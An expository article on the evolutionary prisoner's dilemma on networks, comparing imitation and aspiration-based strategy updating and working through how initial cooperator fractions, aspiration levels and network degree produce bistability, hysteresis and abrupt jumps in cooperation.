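# Cooperation in the networked prisoner's dilemma: dependence on initial conditions, bistability and abrupt transitions

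## The game, the network and the rules for changing strategy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Biologists, economists and physicists use the game as a minimal model of the conflict between individual and common interest. In the networked version, many players occupy the nodes of a network, play with their neighbours, and revise their choices from time to time by a fixed rule. In evolutionary game theory, which studies such populations, players only react to what they or others have earned and are not assumed to reason ahead.

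The main quantity is ρ, the fraction of players who cooperate at a given time. A typical simulation starts with a chosen fraction ρ0 of cooperators placed at random on the network and runs until ρ settles. In many settings the final value does not depend on ρ0 and changes smoothly with the payoffs. In other settings, populations that differ only in ρ0 can end in different states, or a small change in one payoff can eliminate most cooperation. Whether either happens depends on the payoffs, the network and the revision rule.

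### The payoffs

Two cooperators each receive the reward R, and two defectors each receive the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection is the better reply to either choice because T > R and P > S, but mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation because R > P. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) uses T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5 as a representative example.

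Most studies use fewer than four free payoffs, and two reduced forms are common. In the benefit-cost game, also called the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b > c, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The example above is of this kind, with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) reduces the game to a single parameter r, the cost divided by the net benefit b − c. The "weak" game fixes R = 1 and S = P = 0, so only the temptation T > 1 can vary. A player who faces a defector then earns nothing either way, so defection earns more than cooperation only against cooperators.

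| Form | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost game | b | b − c | 0 | −c |
| One-parameter benefit-cost game | 1 + r | 1 | 0 | −r |
| Weak game | T (often written b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The letter b can mislead readers of this literature because it stands for the benefit in the benefit-cost game and the temptation in the weak game. A larger b therefore helps cooperators in the first game but hurts them in the second. *Predicting transitions in cooperation levels from network connectivity* (Zhuk, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues, 2021) uses both forms.

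### The networks

A player's degree k is its number of neighbours. On a square lattice, every player has degree four if only adjacent sites count as neighbours, or eight if diagonal sites count too. Simulations usually join opposite edges of the lattice so that no player is on a border. In a random regular network, every player also has the same degree, but the links are random. Two neighbours of the same player are often neighbours of each other on the eight-neighbour lattice, but almost never in a large random regular network.

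The other two standard networks have unequal degrees. An Erdős–Rényi network links each pair of players with the same probability, so degrees scatter around an average. In a scale-free network, the share of players with degree k falls off as a power of k, with an exponent typically between 2 and 3 (*Evolutionary Games on Networks*, 2023). Most players have few neighbours, while a handful of hubs have very many. To separate the effect of how links are arranged from the effect of how many there are, researchers commonly compare networks with the same average degree, as in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

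The extreme case is the complete network, in which everyone plays everyone else. This is the well-mixed population. All players occupy equivalent positions, so the single number ρ describes the whole state.

### One round

In each round, every player plays the game with each of its neighbours and adds up its payoffs, and then either one player or all players may change strategy. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours out of k earns iR + (k − i)S, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns jT + (k − j)P. In the example game, a cooperator with three neighbours, two of whom cooperate, earns 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, or 0.5 per neighbour.

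For the revision, most of the models that follow use the Fermi formula, which takes its name from a function in physics. A player switches strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(s/θ)).

Here s is a payoff surplus, positive when the player is doing well, and θ is the irrationality, an effective temperature. When θ is close to 0, a player stays if s is positive and switches if s is negative. When θ is very large, a player is equally likely to stay or switch, whatever the payoffs. The two rules differ in what s measures.

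Under the aspiration rule a player compares its payoff with a level m, the average payoff per neighbour that it wants. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks*, define

s = (g/k − m) / M,

where g is the player's total payoff and M is the largest distance from m that a payoff per neighbour can have under the player's current strategy: the larger of |R − m| and |S − m| for a cooperator, and of |T − m| and |P − m| for a defector. Dividing by M keeps s between −1 and 1. Take the cooperator above, with 0.5 per neighbour, and an aspiration of 0.2. Then M = 0.8 and s = 0.375. At θ = 0.1 the player defects next with a probability of about 2%, and at θ = 0.5 with about 32%. If the aspiration is 0.8 instead, s is negative and the probability at θ = 0.1 is about 91%.

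Under the imitation rule, a player compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. In *Deterministic and stochastic cooperation transitions in evolutionary games on networks*, Khalil, Leyva and colleagues (2022) pick a player and one of its neighbours at random. They define s as the player's total payoff minus the neighbour's, divided by T times the larger of their two degrees. Suppose the same cooperator, whose total payoff is 1.5, is compared with a defector of degree three that has two cooperating neighbours and so earns 3. Then s = −1/3, and at θ = 0.1 the cooperator copies the defector with a probability of about 97%, even though an aspiration of 0.2 would have left it satisfied.

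Other versions of imitation do not choose the neighbour at random. In the model of Zhuk and colleagues, each player applies the Fermi formula to its highest-earning neighbour, while in the oldest lattice models players copy the best earner outright. Papers also scale payoffs differently, so the same value of θ can represent different amounts of noise.

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call imitation "extrinsic" because players look at others' payoffs, and aspiration "intrinsic" because they look at their own. Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays, as Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007). Full cooperation and full defection are therefore absorbing states under imitation, meaning that a population that reaches one never leaves it. Under the aspiration rule, a dissatisfied player switches even if all its neighbours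 play the same strategy as it does, so a uniform population can stop being uniform. The aspiration rule also has absorbing states when θ = 0, but they arise because every player is satisfied.

Players can revise their strategies synchronously or asynchronously. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at once, based on the same round. Under asynchronous updating, one randomly chosen player revises per round, so ρ changes by at most 1/N in a population of N. The choice can alter the outcome. Suppose the aspiration is too high for anyone to reach, θ = 0, and 90% of players initially cooperate. With synchronous updating, everyone switches every round, and ρ alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely. With asynchronous updating, ρ drifts to one half and stays near it. The average over time is one half in both cases, but the population in a single round looks quite different. Experiments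 with people mostly use synchronous rounds, but asynchronous revision seems more natural for a society without a central clock.

### Copying in a well-mixed population

Imitation in a well-mixed population is the baseline for everything else, because there the start hardly matters in the prisoner's dilemma. In a large population a cooperator earns Rρ + S(1 − ρ) per partner and a defector earns Tρ + P(1 − ρ). The defector's lead is

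(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ).

Both brackets containing payoffs are positive, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every ρ. In the example game the difference is 0.5 for all ρ, equal to the cost c that defectors avoid.

Now follow the revisions. The cooperator fraction can change only when the two chosen players have different strategies. A defector draws a cooperator as often as a cooperator draws a defector, with probability ρ(1 − ρ) in each case, but the cooperator is the more likely to copy because it earned less. Putting these together, Khalil and colleagues obtain

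dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh(lead / 2Tθ),

with time in units that give each player one chance to revise on average. The function tanh is positive for a positive argument, so ρ falls from every mixed start. In the example game at θ = 0.1, a population that starts with 90% cooperators is down to 10% after about 4.7 units. A start of 99% takes about 2.6 units longer and then follows the same path. The starting fraction sets the waiting time and has no influence on the destination.

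A finite population can reach full cooperation by chance, and it then stays there because that state is absorbing. But the pull towards defection acts over a number of rounds proportional to N, and chance over a number proportional to N², so the two effects are comparable only when θ is about as large as N. For a thousand players, this means payoffs have almost no effect on their choices.

The second concerns mutation, the occasional random change of strategy. With mutation, no state is absorbing, and the long-run average of ρ is the same from every start. Foster and colleagues prove that this average cannot exceed one half under imitation if every defector always earns more than every cooperator, as happens in the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. They first consider the case where everyone has equal payoffs. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" then changes nothing, so the average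 must be exactly one half. Restoring the defectors' advantage makes every switch to cooperation less likely and every switch to defection at least as likely as before, which can only lower the average. The theorem requires mutations to favour neither strategy. It also covers games in which a player would gain by switching to cooperation, as long as defectors still earn more than the cooperators around them, because imitators respond to who currently earns more, not to what they would earn after switching. The bound does not apply to the aspiration rule.

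The first step of this argument fails on a network, because a cooperator and a neighbouring defector can face different shares of cooperators. A cooperator among other cooperators can therefore earn more than a defector at the edge of the group. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the weak game on a square lattice, with every player copying the best earner in its neighbourhood, and found that cooperators formed compact clusters and survived among defectors. As they raised T, the final fraction of cooperators fell in steps, which *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) likens to a staircase.

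### Dependence on the start, bistability, hysteresis and abrupt transitions

Dependence on the start is the broadest of these terms and means that the final cooperator fraction changes with ρ0. It can occur even if no player ever changes strategy. If players follow the aspiration rule with θ = 0 in the example game and their aspiration is below −0.5, even a cooperator surrounded by defectors is satisfied, so a population that starts at ρ = 0.1 or 0.9 stays there. None of these states is an attractor, because if a few cooperators are converted into defectors, ρ stays at its new value.

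Bistability requires two attracting states for the same parameters, each of which recovers from small disturbances. The simplest case is the Stag Hunt, which lies just outside the prisoner's dilemma. Lowering T from 1.5 to 0.5 in the example game produces it, because T is then below R and the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. In a well-mixed population cooperators earn 1.5ρ − 0.5 per partner and defectors earn 0.5ρ, so cooperators earn more when ρ is above one half and defectors earn more when it is below. Under imitation with θ = 0, a large population that starts at ρ = 0.6 ends in full cooperation, and one that starts at ρ = 0.4 ends in full defection. If a few defectors appear in the cooperating population, they soon copy the majority and cooperate again.

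Hysteresis appears when an experimenter raises a parameter and then lowers it while the population keeps its current state. In the same Stag Hunt, suppose rare errors keep a few players of each strategy in the population while T rises slowly. The dividing value of ρ is 0.5/(1.5 − T), which climbs from one half at T = 0.5 to 1 at T = 1. A nearly all-cooperating population therefore keeps cooperating until T is close to 1, then collapses to defection. Lowering T back to 0.5 leaves it defecting, because ρ is now near 0, far below the dividing value. Restarting every run from the same ρ0 hides this effect, so an experimenter has to carry the population over from one value of T to the next to see it.

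An abrupt transition is a jump in the final cooperator fraction at a particular value of a parameter or initial condition. Bistability can cause such a jump: with ρ0 fixed at 0.6, the Stag Hunt above goes from full cooperation to full defection as T passes 2/3. A jump can also occur in a prisoner's dilemma when the initial condition is not varied. Segovia-Martin reran the weak game on a lattice of 100 × 100 players with eight neighbours each, who copied the best earner synchronously, and averaged 1,000 runs of 100 steps at each value of T. The cooperator fraction was about 0.43 at T = 1.60, 0.21 at T = 1.65 and 0.0002 at T = 1.67. All the runs began with each player equally likely to cooperate or defect, so the drop alone is not evidence of two attracting states. The value of T at which the drop occurs depends on the set-up. In the 1992 version that *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity*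 (2022) describes, for example, each player also plays against itself, which gives every cooperator an extra R.

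## Aspirations in a well-mixed population: which starting points persist

In a well-mixed population, a player's payoff per partner depends only on whether the player cooperates or defects. Under the aspiration rule, all cooperators are therefore satisfied or dissatisfied together, as are all defectors, and at θ = 0 this makes the model simple enough to solve by hand. Imitation eliminates cooperators from a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma however many there are at the start, but under the aspiration rule they can persist if there are enough of them initially.

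The rule, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift, is older than the network models. Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998) analysed it for games with two players and two choices in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) treats θ = 0 as the limit in which players are "strict". Most later work kept P = 0, R = 1, an aspiration between 0 and 1 and a fair amount of randomness. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues dropped these restrictions in 2023, allowing any payoffs and any aspiration, including negative ones. A player with a negative aspiration tolerates a loss if it is small enough.

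### The force on the cooperator fraction

Let F(ρ) be the rate at which defectors turn into cooperators minus the rate at which cooperators turn into defectors. Then

dρ/dt = F(ρ),

with time again in units that give each player one chance to revise on average. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues call F a force, because ρ moves like a particle that something pushes along a line against heavy friction: it goes up where F is positive, down where F is negative, and its speed is proportional to F.

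At θ = 0 the force can take only four forms. The revising player is a cooperator with probability ρ and a defector with probability 1 − ρ, and it always switches if it is dissatisfied.

| Who is dissatisfied | F(ρ) | Where ρ goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | It stays where it is |
| Cooperators only | −ρ | Down, towards 0 |
| Defectors only | 1 − ρ | Up, towards 1 |
| Everybody | 1 − 2ρ | Towards one half |

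Payoffs depend on ρ, so a population can move from one row of this table to another as ρ changes. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues distinguish four kinds of state in which it can settle.

Consensus means that everybody cooperates or everybody defects. Full defection attracts nearby populations when P ≥ m > S, because defectors among defectors are then satisfied and a stray cooperator is not. Full cooperation attracts them when R ≥ m > T. No prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition, because T is larger than R. Whenever cooperators among cooperators are satisfied, a stray defector earns even more and has no reason to switch to cooperation.

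The coexistence state, ρ = 1/2, is attracting when cooperators and defectors are both dissatisfied at and near this state. Every player then switches strategy at every opportunity, so the flows between the two strategies balance only when the two groups are the same size.

Absorbing states, in which everyone is satisfied, usually span an interval of ρ values, both in finite populations and in the limit of infinite size.

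F jumps at any ρ where one of the groups becomes satisfied, and a discontinuous state is located at such a jump. If F is positive just below the jump and negative just above it, the population is pushed to the jump from both sides and stays there, even though F is never zero nearby.

### The prisoner's dilemma worked through

In the example game, with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a cooperator earns ρ − 0.5(1 − ρ) = 1.5ρ − 0.5 per partner and a defector earns 1.5ρ. Cooperators are satisfied when ρ is at least (2m + 1)/3, and defectors when ρ is at least 2m/3, so the cooperators' threshold exceeds the defectors' by 1/3. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, a population can therefore cross up to three zones, always in the same order: everybody is dissatisfied, only the cooperators are dissatisfied, and nobody is dissatisfied.

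A start in the top zone persists. What happens to any other start depends on the aspiration.

If m is −0.5 or less, the top zone covers all starting points, so every start persists. If m is between −0.5 and 0, there is no bottom zone, because a defector is content even when all its partners defect. Starts below (2m + 1)/3 then lie in the middle zone, where F = −ρ, so the population falls to full defection.

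For m between 0 and 0.75, all three zones exist. A population in the middle zone loses cooperators until ρ reaches 2m/3. At that point, defectors have so few cooperators to exploit that they also fall below their aspiration, and some start to cooperate. In the bottom zone, F = 1 − 2ρ is positive, so ρ rises to the same value. Populations in both zones therefore end at 2m/3, a discontinuous state.

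When m is above 0.75, the point 2m/3 is higher than one half. A population that falls out of the middle zone then enters a region where everyone is dissatisfied and F is still negative, so the population continues down to one half. The top zone disappears when m exceeds 1, the most that a cooperator can earn.

| m | Starts that persist | Where the others end | ρ0 = 0.1 ends at | ρ0 = 0.5 ends at | ρ0 = 0.9 ends at |
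|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | all | – | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 and above | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 and above | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 and above | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 1 | only 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, even full cooperation is a borderline case, because cooperators earn exactly their aspiration. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues let such players switch half of the time, so a population that starts with full cooperation also ends up with half its players cooperating.

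In the table, the final state depends less on the initial one as the aspiration m rises. At m = −0.6 the two are the same. At m = 0.4 all starting points below 0.6 lead to the same outcome, and at m = 1 practically all starting points do. The range of starting points that persist shrinks steadily with m, but the outcome for any one starting point changes abruptly. A starting point ρ0 persists as long as m does not exceed 1.5ρ0 − 0.5, the payoff that its cooperators earn in the first round. A population that starts at 0.5 therefore stays there up to m = 0.25, but at m = 0.26 it ends at 0.17.

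Where cooperation falls to 2m/3, the share of cooperators drops by exactly one third of the population, whatever its starting value, because the two thresholds are that far apart. In the benefit-cost game the thresholds are (m + c)/b and m/b, so the drop is c/b, the cost of cooperating relative to the benefit. Populations that start with less than one third cooperators lose all of them, and those that start above five sixths fall to one half.

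Aguilar-Janita and colleagues simulated this game with 10,000 players from ρ0 = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, running each simulation for about 100,000 time units. At low aspirations the cooperator fraction stayed at its initial value. It dropped abruptly at an aspiration that depended on ρ0, and at high aspirations it was one half from every start. By the formula above, the three drops occur at m = −0.35, 0.25 and 0.85. In the simulations, the half-and-half region began at about 0.8, which roughly agrees with the exact values of 0.75 for the two lower starts and 0.85 for the highest. Such long runs are not needed at θ = 0. With m = 0.4, a population starting at 0.5 takes about 0.63 time units to fall to its final level, and one starting at 0.1 takes about 0.27 to rise to it.

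The same paper concludes that cooperation generally rises with aspiration. At θ = 0 this is true of the state to which populations fall, where cooperation is 2m/3, but a given population can cooperate less as aspiration rises. A population that starts at 0.5 stays there up to m = 0.25, then drops to 0.17, and returns to 0.5 only when m reaches 0.75. For a population that starts at 0.9, a higher aspiration can only reduce cooperation from its starting level.

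### Life at the discontinuous state

Individual players keep switching strategies even after cooperation reaches its final level of 2m/3. At m = 0.4, this level is 0.267. Cooperators then earn −0.1 per partner and are always dissatisfied, so they switch to defection at a rate of 0.267. Defectors make up 0.733 of the population, so they must be dissatisfied 36% of the time for the switches in each direction to balance. This happens because the number of cooperators fluctuates around the threshold. When there is one cooperator too few, every defector is dissatisfied, and the next few revisions are likely to push the number back up, after which only cooperators switch. With asynchronous updating, the number of cooperators stays within a handful of the threshold, even among 10,000 players.

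This also explains why cooperators cannot make up more than half the population in such a state. Even if every defector were always dissatisfied, the flow into cooperation would match the flow out of it only when the two groups were equal in size.

Foster and colleagues remark that under the aspiration rule the population spends much of its time in states where most players achieve the payoff they aspire to. This holds for the starting points that persist, where every player does. It becomes less accurate for the discontinuous state as m grows, because the average share of satisfied players there is 1 − 2ρ, which falls from 87% at m = 0.1 to 47% at m = 0.4 and 7% at m = 0.7.

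### One attracting state and many that merely persist

At m = 0.4 there is one attracting state, at 0.27, and a continuum of absorbing states from 0.6 to 1, none of which attracts its neighbours. A population that starts at 0.83 stays there, and if it then loses a few cooperators, it does not regain them. A population at 0.27 recovers from such a loss within a fraction of a time unit. The value 0.9 appears in the table only because it was one of the three starting points, so the row does not show bistability between 0.27 and 0.9.

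The difference matters when shocks repeatedly disturb the population. Within the upper range, nothing pushes ρ back after a small shock, and once ρ falls below 0.6 the population slides to 0.27. Returning would take a single shock that converts a third of all players to cooperation. Even a little irrationality causes small shocks continually, which makes the upper range metastable at best.

The same holds for any choice of prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every ρ, so whenever cooperators are satisfied, defectors are too. The "Defectors only" row of the first table, the only one that pushes ρ to 1, therefore never applies. Because both payoffs rise with ρ, the other three rows always come in the same order as in the example. They allow at most one attracting state, which lies at or below one half. Under this rule, any cooperation above that level comes from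 the initial state.

Two attracting states, or more, require a different game. To find which games have them, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues reduce the four payoffs and the aspiration to two numbers,

σ = (S − m) / |R − m| and τ = (T − m) / |P − m|.

The first ratio measures how far a cooperator's payoff is above or below its aspiration m when it meets a defector, in units of the gap when it meets another cooperator. The second does the same for a defector who meets a cooperator, relative to meeting another defector. These two ratios and the signs of R − m and P − m completely determine the dynamics. In the example game, R and P are both above the aspiration when m < 0, only R is when m lies between 0 and 1, and neither is when m > 1. Earlier papers used P = 0, R = 1 and m between 0 and 1, so they covered only the middle case.

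Under the aspiration rule, a prisoner's dilemma and a Stag Hunt can have the same dynamics. At m = 0.5 the example game has σ = −2 and τ = 2, and starts from 2/3 upwards persist while the others go to 1/3. The Stag Hunt with T = 1.5, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2.5 has the same σ, τ and signs at this aspiration, so it behaves the same way from every start. Imitators, by contrast, end in full defection in the first game and reach full cooperation in the second from any ρ0 above 5/6. Players who follow the aspiration rule compare the payoff of each strategy only with m, so it makes no difference to them which strategy has the higher payoff.

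The clearest case of several attracting states in the 2023 paper is σ = τ = −2 with R and P both above the aspiration, for example R = P = 1, S = T = −2 and m = 0. This is a coordination game, in which players do better when they meet their own kind. It cannot be a prisoner's dilemma because T is below R. Cooperators earn 3ρ − 2 and are satisfied when ρ is at least 2/3, while defectors earn 1 − 3ρ and are satisfied when ρ is at most 1/3. If ρ starts below 1/3, only defectors are satisfied and the population ends in full defection. If ρ starts above 2/3, only cooperators are satisfied and the population ends in full cooperation. Between these values nobody is satisfied, and ρ goes to 1/2.

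In the coordination game, all three end states recover from small disturbances, and the final fraction as a function of ρ0 is a staircase with flat steps at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma at m = 0.5, the final fraction stays at 1/3 up to ρ0 = 2/3, jumps there by one third, and then equals ρ0. Both curves have jumps, so they could easily be confused in a simulation with only a few values of ρ0. More closely spaced values would distinguish them, because the upper part of the curve is level in the coordination game and sloped in the prisoner's dilemma.

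### Changing the timing or the rule

The force F describes asynchronous updating. At moderate aspirations, synchronous updating can lead to a different final state. In the example game at m = 0.4, if half of the players cooperate at first, the cooperators earn 0.25, which is less than they aspire to, and all switch to defection in the same round. Everybody then earns 0 and is dissatisfied, so in the next round all players switch to cooperation. They earn 1 each and keep cooperating. If a tenth of the players cooperate at first, all players are dissatisfied, so the fraction of cooperators flips to 0.9 in one round and stays there. With asynchronous updating, both populations would have ended at 0.27.

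For any aspiration between 0 and 0.75, the same reasoning shows that every starting point ends up in the range that persists. This requires the whole population to be dissatisfied at the same moment and to react before anyone's payoff changes. It is less clear whether the result partly holds on a network, though Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found substantial cooperation in a 2025 study when rational players with moderate aspirations revised synchronously.

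What dissatisfied players do can matter as much as when they do it. In *Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate*, Lim and Wittek (2018) listed all 16 deterministic rules that determine a player's next strategy from its present strategy and whether it is satisfied. They looked for rules with two properties: players should choose differently when satisfied than when dissatisfied, and satisfied players should defect to save the cost of cooperating. Only the rule in the paper's title has both properties. Players who follow it defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied.

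In the example game at θ = 0, this rule moves the persisting starts from the top zone to the middle one. Cooperators there are dissatisfied and go on cooperating, and defectors are satisfied and go on defecting. At m = 0.4, a start between 0.27 and 0.60 therefore persists, a lower one rises to 0.27, and a higher one falls to 0.60. The interval as a whole attracts the population, but no single point within it does. Lim and Wittek studied the rule with some randomness, which picks out one point. In a game with b = 1, their approximation of that point tends to m + c/2, the middle of the interval from m to m + c, as the randomness vanishes. The outcome can lie above one half, which happens under the usual rule only if the population starts there. The two properties that single out the rule rest on psychological plausibility, and whether people or animals behave this way is a separate question.

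A fixed aspiration is also a strong assumption, because people who do well tend to expect more. If players in the example game instead aspired to the population's current average payoff, which equals ρ, cooperators would always earn less than they aspired to and defectors would earn more. Cooperation would then die out from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors, as it does under imitation.

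Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) studied aspirations that follow a population statistic such as the average payoff. In their model each player meets one randomly drawn partner per period, and dissatisfied players switch faster the further they fall short. If players respond strongly enough, a constant positive share of them, always less than half, cooperates in the long run. Cooperation can persist because cooperators who happen to meet cooperators are content, whatever the rest of the population does. When the aspiration lies between P and R, the players who fall short are those who met a defector. Among them, cooperators earned S and defectors earned the higher payoff P, so the cooperators switch faster, and the flows between the two strategies can balance only if cooperators are the minority.

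Płatkowski (2015), in *Aspiration-based full cooperation in finite systems of players*, derived conditions under which a finite well-mixed population with adapting aspirations reaches full cooperation from every initial configuration, for any group size. However, results by Posch and colleagues for two-player games suggest that in many social interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff cannot lead to an efficient outcome, even when aspirations can evolve or be learned.

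## Aspirations on a network: local thresholds and sudden jumps

In a well-mixed population all cooperators earn the same, so they all become dissatisfied at the same aspiration. On a network, one cooperator can be content among other cooperators while another, surrounded by defectors, is about to switch. The outcome still depends on the initial conditions, but also on where the cooperators are, and the single drop in cooperation in the well-mixed model becomes a series of smaller jumps.

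Aguilar-Janita and colleagues extended their model to networks in 2025. For the prisoner's dilemma, they simulated the example game (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5) with 500 players on random regular, Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks, with an average of three to six neighbours per player. They used aspirations from −0.6 to 1.6 and initial values of ρ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each run lasted 5,000 time units, and they averaged ρ over the last 1,000 and over 50 networks and starting arrangements. The results below are for θ = 0 unless another value is given.

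### The list of possible payoffs

A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours out of k earns an average of −0.5 + 1.5i/k per neighbour, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns 1.5j/k. Since i and j are whole numbers from 0 to k, each strategy has only k + 1 possible payoffs. With four neighbours, a cooperator can earn −0.5, −0.125, 0.25, 0.625 or 1, and a defector can earn 0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.125 or 1.5.

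At θ = 0 a player's choice depends only on whether its payoff reaches m. Raising m from 0.26 to 0.37 changes nobody's behaviour in any arrangement, because no possible payoff lies between the two. Raising it from 0.37 to 0.38 makes every defector with exactly one cooperating neighbour dissatisfied at once, which causes the jumps. A well-mixed population also has a discrete set of possible payoffs, but with thousands of neighbours they are so close together that they look continuous.

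The next table converts the list for k = 4 into the number of cooperating neighbours a player needs. The last two columns give the share of dissatisfied players when half the population cooperates and cooperators are placed at random.

| Aspiration m | A cooperator needs | A defector needs | Dissatisfied cooperators | Dissatisfied defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
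| −0.5 to −0.125 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| −0.125 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 31% | 0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 3 | 1 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | 3 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4 | 3 | 94% | 69% |
| 1 to 1.125 | never satisfied | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| 1.125 to 1.5 | never satisfied | 4 | 100% | 94% |
| above 1.5 | never satisfied | never satisfied | 100% | 100% |

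With m = 0.1 and ρ0 = 0.5, the initial state persists in the well-mixed population, where cooperators earn 0.25 and defectors 0.75. On a square lattice the average payoffs are the same, but individual payoffs vary. Out of every 16 cooperators, one has no cooperating neighbour and four have one, so 31% fall short of the aspiration. Defectors fall short only if they have no cooperating neighbour, as one in 16 (6%) do. If all players revise at once, ρ drops from 0.5 to about 0.375 in the first round.

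After that the lattice can divide into parts where players keep their strategies and parts where they keep switching. Four cooperators in a two-by-two square have two cooperating neighbours each, earn at least 0.25, and never switch. The defectors next to them earn at least 0.375 and never switch either. A player whose four neighbours all defect earns 0 as a defector and −0.5 as a cooperator, so it is dissatisfied both ways and switches back and forth until one of its neighbours changes.

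### Which of the first cooperators remain

For aspirations of 0 or less, every defector is satisfied, so ρ can only fall. How far it falls depends on how many cooperators lose support when others switch to defection.

When the aspiration is between −0.5 and −0.125, a cooperator with four neighbours needs at least one cooperating neighbour to keep cooperating. Only cooperators with no cooperating neighbours switch, so their switching lowers no other cooperator's payoff. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues estimate the loss of cooperators as the probability that a player starts as a cooperator surrounded by defectors, which is ρ0(1 − ρ0)^k on a regular network. For k = 4, this is 0.031 when ρ0 = 0.5, 0.066 when ρ0 = 0.1 (two thirds of all cooperators), and less than 0.0001 when ρ0 = 0.9.

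For aspirations between −0.125 and 0, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. Losses of cooperation can spread because a cooperator that begins with exactly two becomes dissatisfied as soon as either of them switches. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues describe the change as complete after one round for any negative aspiration, but with four neighbours this is exact only up to −0.125.

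The final level on a large random regular network follows from a short calculation. Let u be the probability that a given neighbour of a player starts as a cooperator and can rely on at least one of its other three neighbours. Together with the player itself, that makes the two it needs. Then

u = ρ0[1 − (1 − u)³].

The player in turn stays a cooperator if at least two of its four neighbours are of this kind, so the final cooperator fraction is

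ρ = ρ0[1 − (1 − u)⁴ − 4u(1 − u)³].

For ρ0 = 0.5 the solution is u = 0.38 and ρ = 0.25, whereas a single round of switching would leave ρ = 0.34. The equation for u has a positive solution only if ρ0 is above 1/3. Below that value practically all cooperators disappear, and just above it only a few survive. The surviving fraction therefore rises gradually on the random network, whereas it jumps in the well-mixed population. There, at m = −0.05, all cooperators disappear if ρ0 is just below 0.3, and none do if it is 0.3. On a square lattice cooperators can survive from lower starting fractions, because any two-by-two square of cooperators present at the start survives.

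The order in which players revise has no influence on these outcomes, since a cooperator that cannot keep enough support switches sooner or later in any order. Above m = 0 defectors begin to switch too. The surviving cooperators still have enough support from each other, so they go on cooperating, but their share is now a floor under ρ and no longer its final value. The same calculation gives these floors for a random regular network with four neighbours:

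| Aspiration m | A cooperator needs | From ρ0 = 0.1 | From ρ0 = 0.5 | From ρ0 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.125 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| −0.125 to 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 to 0.625 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When cooperators need three cooperating neighbours, the floor again jumps abruptly, from zero for every ρ0 below 8/9 to 0.66 at 8/9. Because ρ0 = 0.9 is only just above this threshold, the placement of the first defectors in a network of 500 players could determine how many cooperators remain.

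### Jumps in the simulations

On random regular networks, the simulated cooperator fraction ρ changed abruptly where the aspiration m passed a possible payoff. As m increased, ρ fell where m passed a cooperator's payoff and rose where it passed a defector's, because dissatisfied cooperators defect and dissatisfied defectors cooperate. With three or six neighbours, most cooperator payoffs equal defector payoffs. When m passes one of these shared payoffs, cooperators and defectors become dissatisfied together, and ρ can rise or fall.

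A value on the list produces a jump only if some players earn it. For example, −0.5 is on every list, but a population that starts at 0.9 has almost no isolated cooperators, so it shows no visible change there. The payoffs and the degree alone determine the positions of the jumps, while their sizes depend on the arrangement the population has reached.

The curves for Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks are more irregular because each degree has its own set of possible payoffs. A player with 50 neighbours has 51 possible payoffs per strategy, only 0.03 apart, so many small jumps merge into an uneven slope. The level stretch after −0.5 ends when the best-connected player can become dissatisfied even with one cooperating neighbour. This stretch is 0.375 wide on a regular network with four neighbours per player, but 0.03 wide if the largest hub has 50.

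Players with few neighbours, by contrast, make the first drop larger, because they are more likely to have no cooperator among their neighbours. In a common type of scale-free network, which grows by adding players who each bring two links, about half the players have only two neighbours. Averaging (1 − ρ0)^k over this network's degrees gives a loss of about 0.08 from a start of 0.5, compared with 0.03 on a random regular network with the same average degree.

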